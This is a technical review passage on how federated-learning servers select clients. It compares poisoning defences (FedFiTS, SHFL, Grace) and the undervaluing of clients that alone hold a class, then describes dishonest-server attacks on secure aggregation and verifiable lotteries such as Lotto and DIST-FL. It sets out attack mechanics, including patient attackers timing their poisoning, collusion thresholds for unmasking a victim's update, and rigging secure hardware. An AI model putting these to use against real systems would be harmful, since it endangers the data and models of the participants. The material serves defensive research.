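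Long gaps between a client's turns also weaken defences that rely on past gradients. MAB-RFL multiplies a client's stored updates by $0.1^g$ if it last took part $g$ rounds ago. They count for a tenth after one round and a ten-billionth after ten, so under rotation the outlier test effectively uses only the current update. A slower discount would keep more history, but the older updates would come from an earlier version of the model. FLARE has a related problem because its third score rewards frequent participation. A client that takes part in every tenth round scores only 0.37, even with perfectly regular response times. Neither paper tests how detection changes as the gaps grow.

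### Honest clients that look like attackers

More observations help only if the test's mistakes are random. A hospital that treats a rare disease may send unusual updates every time. If the test flags 80% of them, after 20 turns the server excludes the hospital with the same 99.9% probability as an attacker. MAB-RFL's outlier test is especially risky for such clients because it rejects the smaller of two clusters of updates whenever their directions differ enough.

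There is some evidence that skewed data alone don't cause much harm. FPD uses a similar outlier test. When 30% of clients were malicious and sent LIE updates, it reached 53.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most skewed split, compared with 54.4% for plain averaging without attackers. But with 50 clients and ten classes, each class was probably the main one for about five clients, so no class depended on a single client. Overall accuracy could also stay high even if the model failed on a rare class.

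The clearest evidence on clients with unique data comes from Huang (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology. It studies "Mavericks", clients that alone hold a class, such as a children's hospital with most of the data on paediatric cardiology. One way to score contributions is the Shapley value, which averages how much a client improves the model across all possible subsets of the cohort:

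$$SV(k) = \sum_{A \subseteq S \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|S|-|A|-1)!}{|S|!}\, \delta_k(A)$$

Here $S$ is the cohort and $\delta_k(A)$ is the improvement from adding client $k$ to the subset $A$. Suppose an ordinary client alone lowers the loss by 0.5, a Maverick alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.7. The ordinary client scores (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55 and the Maverick scores (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15, even though the model can't learn the missing class without the Maverick.

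Huang trained image models with 50 clients, five per round, one of them a Maverick. Accuracy rose when the Maverick took part, yet its Shapley value stayed below the cohort's average until about round 160 of 200. A server that selected clients by Shapley value therefore rarely chose the Maverick early in training, when including it would have helped the model most. The experiments included only honest clients, so they show that a performance score undervalues Mavericks but don't measure how often an attack detector would exclude them.

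The effect on training speed was mixed. These are the rounds needed to reach 99% of the accuracy that random selection achieved, when the server gave clients with more data more weight:

| Dataset | Random | By Shapley value | FedEMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 111 | 80 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 132 | 107 |
| STL-10 | 180 | 181 | 95 |

When all clients had equal weight, selection by Shapley value was slower than random selection on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it needed 184 rounds instead of 141. A Maverick holds more data than other clients in this setup, so weighting clients by data size partly makes up for how rarely it is selected.

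FedEMD, Huang's own method, favours clients whose label mix differs most from the population's, but reduces the Mavericks' chances of selection later in training. Another rule, FedFast, included a Maverick in almost every round and usually failed to reach the target within 200 rounds, so always choosing Mavericks doesn't solve the problem either. FedEMD works out the label mix from what clients report about their own data, so a malicious client could get selected in early rounds by claiming to hold a class that nobody else has.

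## Can screening and rotation be combined?

A server can combine screening and rotation by appointing a team of clients for a limited time and then reassessing the whole population, or by removing suspicious clients first and rotating among the rest.

### Teams with a time limit

Kahenga, Bagula and colleagues (2025), in *FedFiTS*, appoint teams, mainly with hospitals in mind. In an earlier version, Kahenga (2023), in *Fedfast*, had kept each team for a fixed number of rounds. FedFiTS can also replace a team early. Training goes like this:

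1. In round 1, every client trains and the server averages all the models.
2. In round 2, every client trains again. The server scores them all, and those at or above a threshold form the team. It averages only the team's models.
3. In the following rounds, only the team trains. When its time is up, the server repeats step 2 with the whole population.

The score combines client $k$'s share of all the data, $q_k$, with a measure of performance, $\theta_k$:

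$$\text{score}_k = \alpha q_k + (1-\alpha)\theta_k, \qquad \theta_k = \arccos\frac{GL_k + LL_k}{\sqrt{(GL_k+LL_k)^2 + (GA_k+LA_k)^2}}$$

$GL_k$ and $GA_k$ are the loss and accuracy of the global model on the client's test data, and $LL_k$ and $LA_k$ are those of the client's own newly trained model. The angle $\theta_k$ is near 0 when losses are high and accuracy is low, and it approaches $\pi/2$, or 1.57, as losses vanish. (The printed formula groups the terms under the root differently, which would make the fraction exceed 1 at high losses. The form above follows the paper's geometric definition.)

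The threshold is the average score, lowered by a tolerance $\beta$:

$$\text{threshold} = (1-\beta) \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{score}_k$$

Suppose ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data and $\alpha = 0.5$. On nine of them, the global model has a loss of 0.5 and an accuracy of 80%, while the local model has a loss of 0.3 and an accuracy of 90%. Each of these nine has an angle of 1.13 and a score of 0.62. The tenth hospital has some wrong labels. On its data, the global model has a loss of 1.4 and an accuracy of 60%, while the local model has a loss of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%, giving the hospital a score of 0.36. The average score is 0.59. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ gives a threshold of 0.53, which excludes the tenth hospital, while $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the threshold to 0.29, which admits it.

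Even with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, which weights data and performance equally, the amount of data has almost no influence on the score because the two numbers are on different scales. With 200 clients, the average data share is 0.005, while the angle is usually around 1.

To decide when to reassess, the server adds up the team's angles in each round and calls the total $\theta(t)$. A counter $p$ rises by 1 whenever the total is lower than in the previous round and otherwise returns to 0. The server reassesses everyone in round $t+1$ if

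$$p(t+1) \ge \text{PFT} \quad \text{or} \quad (t+1) \bmod \text{MSL} = 0$$

PFT is the number of consecutive declines that trigger a reassessment, and MSL is the maximum length of a team's term. If PFT is 2 and MSL is 10, the server reassesses in rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on, and sooner if performance falls twice in a row. Kahenga and colleagues recommend long terms and a low tolerance for decline.

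Excluded clients get another chance at every reassessment, but if the scores stay the same, so does the team. The convergence proof assumes that every client always has some minimum chance of joining, but the published algorithm has no step that guarantees this.

The timetable also helps a patient attacker. A malicious client could behave well in round 10, join the team and attack in rounds 11 to 19, when the server checks only the team's total. A backdoor would hardly lower that total. A bad choice lasts until the next draw, as it does when a server keeps a random cohort for several rounds. Each client also computes its own angle, so a malicious client can falsely report a good one.

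### FedFiTS under attack

Kahenga and colleagues tested FedFiTS on MNIST digits and on chest X-rays showing healthy lungs or pneumonia. They compared it with federated averaging over all clients on MNIST, and with random selection and Power-of-Choice on the X-rays.

| Task | Selection | No attack | Under attack | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 clients | All clients | 95.9% | 93.2% | 2.7 |
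| MNIST, 200 clients | FedFiTS | 98.9% | 98.1% | 0.8 |
| X-rays, 10 clients | Random | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| X-rays, 10 clients | Power-of-Choice | 95.0% | 93.0% | 2.0 |
| X-rays, 10 clients | FedFiTS | 96.4% | 95.7% | 0.7 |
| X-rays, 156 clients | Random | 94.6% | 91.3% | 3.3 |
| X-rays, 156 clients | Power-of-Choice | 95.0% | 91.3% | 3.7 |
| X-rays, 156 clients | FedFiTS | 96.8% | 94.0% | 2.8 |

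FedFiTS was the most accurate method in every attack setting, but it had much of that lead even without an attack. On MNIST, it led by 4.9 points under attack and by 3.0 points when all clients were honest. On X-rays with 156 clients, the attack lowered FedFiTS's accuracy almost as much as it lowered random selection's. With 100 clients, the attack lowered FedFiTS's accuracy by 2.0 points and random selection's by 1.2.

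The MNIST comparison used a term of one round, so the server reassessed every client each round. It therefore tests screening but not whether keeping a team is safe. Kahenga and colleagues didn't compare FedFiTS with a robust aggregation rule on either task. FedFiTS can itself fall back on the median or Krum, and they didn't measure how much that contributes. They also don't report what share of the clients was malicious.

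The X-ray comparison was a weak test of Power-of-Choice. With 156 clients, the server drew 124 candidates and trained 113 of them, so selecting for high loss excluded only 11 candidates. That may be why Power-of-Choice only matched random selection's accuracy under attack. FedFiTS's lead of 2.7 percentage points amounts to about 25 of the 943 test images.

Further tests, in which some clients had compromised data, varied the threshold and the weight on data size. With $\alpha = 0.5$, training converged best at $\beta = 0.1$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 admitted more compromised clients and made the model worse, as in the example with ten hospitals. In another test, a $\beta$ of 0.01 kept all four compromised clients out of the team.

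With $\alpha = 1$, the server scored clients by data size alone, so it kept picking the same large clients and excluding the small ones. Reassessment can't correct this, because a client's data size doesn't depend on how it behaves. A compromised client with a large dataset would stay in the team permanently. Kahenga and colleagues warn that this setting exposes the model to attacks.

The FedFiTS paper also reports the share of clients that took part at least once, as a proxy for fairness. The share was 65% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 78% with $\beta = 0.1$, although the threshold is stricter at $\beta = 0.1$ and should admit fewer clients. Under the published algorithm, both figures should be 100%, since every client takes part in round 1. The figures are therefore poor evidence that FedFiTS spreads participation.

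### Screening first, then a random draw

Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), in *SHFL*, give rotation a more definite role. Their clients are small devices connected to local "edge" servers, which combine the devices' models and pass the results to a central server. Each edge server measures how far every device's model is from the global model:

$$t_i = \lVert M_i - M_{\text{global}} \rVert_2$$

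SHFL removes as many devices as are expected to be malicious, starting with those with the largest distances, and draws the cohort at random from the rest. The score covers only the current round, so unlike MAB-RFL or FLARE, SHFL needs no record of past behavior.

In Tavallaie and colleagues' example, an edge server has ten devices, of which three are expected to be attackers. It removes the three most distant devices and draws a cohort of three from the remaining seven. If the screening removes all three attackers, the cohort contains none. If it removes three honest devices instead, attackers make up three of the remaining seven, and their expected share of the cohort rises from 30% to 43%.

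That is the worst case, and the random draw is what limits it. If a fraction $b$ of clients is malicious and the server removes a fraction $d$ before drawing at random, the expected malicious share can't exceed

$$\frac{b}{1-d}$$

however badly the score misleads the server. With 10% malicious clients and 20% removed, the limit is 12.5%, far below the 98% of turns that the same share could take by lying under Power-of-Choice with 50 candidates.

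The method requires an estimate of the number of attackers at each edge server. If ten attackers are scattered at random over 100 devices and ten edge servers, the average is one per server, but about 26% of the servers have two or more. Removing one device from such a server leaves at least one attacker among the devices that can be selected.

SHFL therefore has a second defence at the central server. It favours edge models that are close to the global model and based on more data. For edge server $i$, with distance $b_i$ and amount of data $D_i$, it computes

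$$x_i = \frac{D_i}{\min_j D_j} \times \frac{\max_j b_j}{b_i}$$

and chooses weights $w_i$ that maximise $\sum_i x_i \log(w_i + 1)$. With ten edge servers, the weights add up to 10 and none can be lower than 0.1. A suspicious edge model can therefore lose nine-tenths of its normal weight.

In the log of one run, this did not work until the third round. Two edge servers each had an attacker among their training clients. Their models received weights of about 1.7 in the first round (twice as much as the others), about 1.4 and 1.5 in the second, and 0.1 in the third. The delay probably occurs because honest models change most at the start of training, so an attacker that limits the size of its update can look closer to the global model than they do.

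### Attacks on SHFL

Tavallaie and colleagues used 100 devices, 30 of which trained in each round. With skewed data, each device held a single class. In projected gradient ascent, attackers train the model to do badly on correctly labelled data, then scale the result so that its size looks normal. In label flipping, the attackers gave their examples random labels. The accuracies are the highest reached within 100 rounds.

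| Attack and data | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | SHFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gradient-ascent attackers, MNIST, skewed | 88% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 78% |
| 10 gradient-ascent attackers, CIFAR-10, skewed | 50% | 11% | 31% | 10% | 49% |
| 40 label flippers, MNIST, skewed | 88% | 75% | 47% | 75% | 86% |
| 40 label flippers, CIFAR-10, skewed | 50% | 31% | 31% | 26% | 38% |
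| 30 label flippers, CIFAR-10, even | 52% | 49% | 31% | 48% | 41% |
| 40 label flippers, CIFAR-10, even | 52% | 48% | 36% | 45% | 46% |

The third row has the best evidence for drawing devices at random after screening. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to one another, and when each device holds one class, these tend to come from the same few groups of devices. Multi-Krum did worse than no defence. SHFL also ranks devices by distance, but it uses the ranking only to remove the worst, and every device that passes has the same chance of training.

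Screening reduced accuracy when the data were evenly distributed and the attack was weak. With 30 label flippers, plain averaging lost only three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and SHFL scored eight points lower than plain averaging. Tavallaie and colleagues suggest that the screening also removed some honest devices. They call this the only case in which SHFL wasn't the most accurate, but plain averaging also beat it by two points with 40 label flippers.

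The experiments don't test the edge servers' selection separately from the central server's weights, so either could be responsible for most of the gain. The competing defences also ran with all 100 devices connected directly to the central server, rather than through edge servers. Peak accuracy also doesn't reflect later failures. In one run with Multi-Krum, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 14.1% at round 26 after several rounds with attackers.

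One set of results looks wrong. SHFL's reported accuracy on evenly distributed Fashion-MNIST data with 30 or 40 label-flipping clients is 97%, nine points higher than plain averaging achieved without any attack. The same figures appear for MNIST, so they may be a copying error.

Both attacks aim to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor planted in small steps would be a harder test of screening by distance.

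### Screening for class coverage

Selecting clients at random does not increase a rare class's chance of being in the cohort. *Robust federated learning client selection with combinatorial class representations and data augmentation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Grace, a method that uses one measure both to find clients with valuable data and to exclude attackers.

Each client first "purifies" its model, which is meant to make it more resistant to backdoors. The client then extracts class representations, which summarize how its model encodes each class, and the server compares them across clients. The server selects combinations of clients whose representations complement each other and excludes clients that look malicious. The representations give the server some information about a client's data without revealing the examples.

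Zhang and colleagues report that Grace improved defence performance against backdoors by more than 50% over the best existing defences. They also report accuracy up to 3.19% higher than with the best existing selection methods, but this was the largest gain, so the typical gain was smaller.

Grace addresses the problem that hospital C, with its rare disease, and hospital D, with its mislabelled scans, can both look unusual. But the purification part of its defence runs on the clients, so a malicious client can skip it. Such a client could also try to send a made-up representation of a class that no other client holds.

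### When the server rigs the selection

All these methods rely on the server to follow its own selection rule. A dishonest server could use its control over the cohort to learn about a particular client's data, even with secure aggregation, which is meant to show the server only the sum of the updates.

In the usual version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 10, clients 1 and 3 share −3, and clients 2 and 3 share 7. If the client with the lower number always adds, the server receives

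$$2 + 10 - 3 = 9, \qquad 5 - 10 + 7 = 2, \qquad 4 + 3 - 7 = 0$$

The total is 11, the same as 2 + 5 + 4, because every mask cancels. None of the three numbers reveals an update on its own.

But if clients 2 and 3 work for the server, they can tell it their updates, 5 and 4, and the server can subtract these from 11 to get client 1's update. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) calls this a biased selection attack. The server picks one victim and fills the rest of the cohort with colluding clients, which can be fake clients it created.

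Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version of the attack without colluding clients. The server selects the victim and some others in one round, and the same others without the victim in the next. If the global model has barely changed between rounds, the difference between the two sums of updates is close to the victim's update. They tried this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, six per round, after the model had converged. From the difference, they could tell whether a given image was in the victim's training data 74.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

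This second attack would be hard to notice under a reuse policy, because consecutive rounds normally have nearly identical cohorts. Random selection would be very unlikely to repeat a cohort with only one client missing.

The server can attack a victim without controlling all the other participants. Secure aggregation must handle clients that drop out, so each client adds a second, private mask and gives the others pieces of the secrets that generate both kinds of mask. Any $t$ of the $s$ participants can reconstruct a secret. For each client, honest participants help remove the pairwise masks if it dropped out or the private mask if it stayed, but never both.

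Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, explain how a server can get around this. It tells one group of honest clients that the victim has dropped out and another group that it has stayed. With $x$ colluding clients, the trick works if

$$x \ge 2t - s$$

In a cohort of 100 with $t = 70$, the server needs 40 colluding clients to reconstruct both secrets. They supply 40 pieces of each secret, and two separate groups of 30 honest clients each supply the remaining 30 pieces of one secret. If 1% of 100,000 clients collude, the server has 1,000 colluding clients to choose from.

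Colluding clients also weaken differential privacy when each participant is supposed to add part of the protective noise. In Jiang and colleagues' example, 40% of the participants added no noise, and the privacy loss after 50 rounds was 11.8 instead of the planned 6 (lower is safer).

### A lottery that clients can check

Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto to take the choice away from the server. It relies on verifiable random functions. Such a function turns a client's secret key and the round number into a number that looks random, along with a proof that anyone with the client's public key can check. The client can't change its number, and nobody else can predict it. A round works as follows:

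1. The server announces the round number and the population size $n$. Clients refuse to continue if $n$ is below an agreed minimum, because a smaller $n$ would raise everyone's chance of selection and let in more colluding clients.
2. Each client computes its number. If the number falls in the lowest $1.3\,s/n$ of the possible range, the client becomes a candidate and sends its number and proof to the server.
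3. The server is supposed to choose $s$ of the candidates at random.
4. Every participant checks the others' proofs and the size of the cohort, then signs the list. If anyone received a different list, the honest clients stop.

The factor of 1.3 makes it likely that there are enough candidates, but it also lets the server cheat to some extent, because in step 3 it can choose to discard only honest candidates. Suppose there are 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them colluding, and the server needs 200 per round. On average there are 260 candidates, including 1.3 colluding ones. By discarding 60 honest candidates, the server can raise the expected share of colluding clients in the round from 0.5% to 0.65%.

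Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the chance that more than $k$ participants in a round are colluding. With $c$ colluding clients in the population and an announced population size at the agreed minimum, the limit is approximately

$$\sum_{j=k+1}^{c} \binom{c}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{c-j}, \qquad p = \frac{1.3\,s}{n}$$

In the example, 5% of the cohort is ten clients, and the chance that more than ten are colluding in a given round is about 1.3 in ten million. The chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is still below one in 10,000. Without Lotto, a dishonest server could fill all 200 places with colluding clients.

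Lotto keeps colluding clients' share of the cohort near their share of the population, so a server that controls half of the population still gets about half of the cohort. To make fake clients harder to create, Lotto requires each client to register with an outside authority, which could demand proof of identity.

In tests with 100 to 700 clients, the safeguard made rounds at most 10% longer and increased network traffic by less than 1%. Participants spent up to 40% more time per round, but this had less effect on the length of the round because they worked in parallel. A variant reduces the clients' work by having the server compute the random numbers from public keys. Jiang and colleagues advise against it because the server could then work out in advance which clients will take part in each round.

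### Score-based selection under Lotto

A lottery can't exactly reproduce a rule such as Oort's, and clients can't check one another's losses or speeds. Jiang and colleagues therefore approximate the rule by having the server remove the clients with the lowest scores and hold the lottery among the rest.

This has the same structure as SHFL, and the same limit on removals applies because a dishonest server could remove only honest clients. If 5% of the population colludes and the server may remove up to 75%, the colluding share of the remaining clients can rise to 5/25, or 20%. Participants enforce the limit by checking the size of the remaining population.

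In the experiments, the server removed every client that ranked in the bottom 20% for speed or for data quality, measured by Oort's loss score. If the two rankings are independent, 64% of clients remain, so a colluding share of 5% could rise to at most 7.8%, before the small advantage from discarding candidates. With 70 of 700 clients per round, these were the speedups in reaching a target:

| Task | Compared with random selection | Compared with Oort |
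|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST handwriting | 2.1 times faster | 1.1 times faster |
| OpenImage photographs | 3.0 times faster | about equal |
| Reddit comments | 1.6 times faster | 1.1 times faster |

So most of Oort's benefit in these tests came from avoiding the worst clients, and picking the very best added little. The simulated response times favored the approximation because a few devices were extremely slow and most were fairly fast. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when most clients are poor and only a few are good.

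Lotto protects privacy, and the experiments included no poisoning. A rule that removes low-loss clients would tend to keep those with wrong labels and slightly increase their share. The lottery also limits that increase. A client that exaggerates its loss can avoid removal, but it then has the same chance of being selected as the other remaining clients.

### Blockchains and secure hardware

Two years before Lotto, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a similar lottery that uses a blockchain, a public record that no single party can rewrite. Clients compute their numbers from recent blockchain entries, and the server publishes a short commitment to the list of winners. A winner that the server leaves out can post its proof to the blockchain and force the server to include it. Lotto's server can discard some honest candidates because they have no such way to appeal.

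Nguyen and colleagues also explain why the numbers shouldn't depend on public information alone. If clients register their own keys and selection depends only on those keys and the round number, colluding clients can wait until everyone else has registered, then try keys until they find ones that will get them selected often. Their protocol prevents this with fresh randomness from the blockchain. In Lotto, the outside authority generates the keys.

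With a million clients and 1% selected per round, the server needed 5.8 seconds to check the proofs, and each client needed 0.03 seconds. But the protocol depends on a secure blockchain, involves fees and has to wait in every round for new entries to become final. It also covers only random selection, while Lotto can use scores.

Neither lottery lets a server screen updates for poisoning if secure aggregation hides them. SHFL's edge servers, for example, need to see each model to measure its distance. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lets the server read every update and has it publish a proof that it followed the announced aggregation procedure. The proof doesn't reveal to outsiders which clients the server included.

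Secure hardware can screen updates without showing them to the operator. But the operator still controls what enters and leaves the hardware, and *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is enough to rig selection. The operator can block updates from certain clients, or restore the hardware to an earlier state and repeat the draw until it gets the cohort it wants. When the operator excluded clients with pictures of trucks, the model's accuracy on trucks was only 12.5%.

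DIST-FL spreads the work over several such machines with different operators. A shared record fixes each round's cohort, so nobody can redraw it. The machine leading a round can combine updates only after more than half of the machines have reported which updates they received and sent the leader any it lacks. With this protection, accuracy on trucks was 84.0%, and training took 2,350 seconds to converge instead of 1,210. The protection holds only if a majority of the operators are honest.
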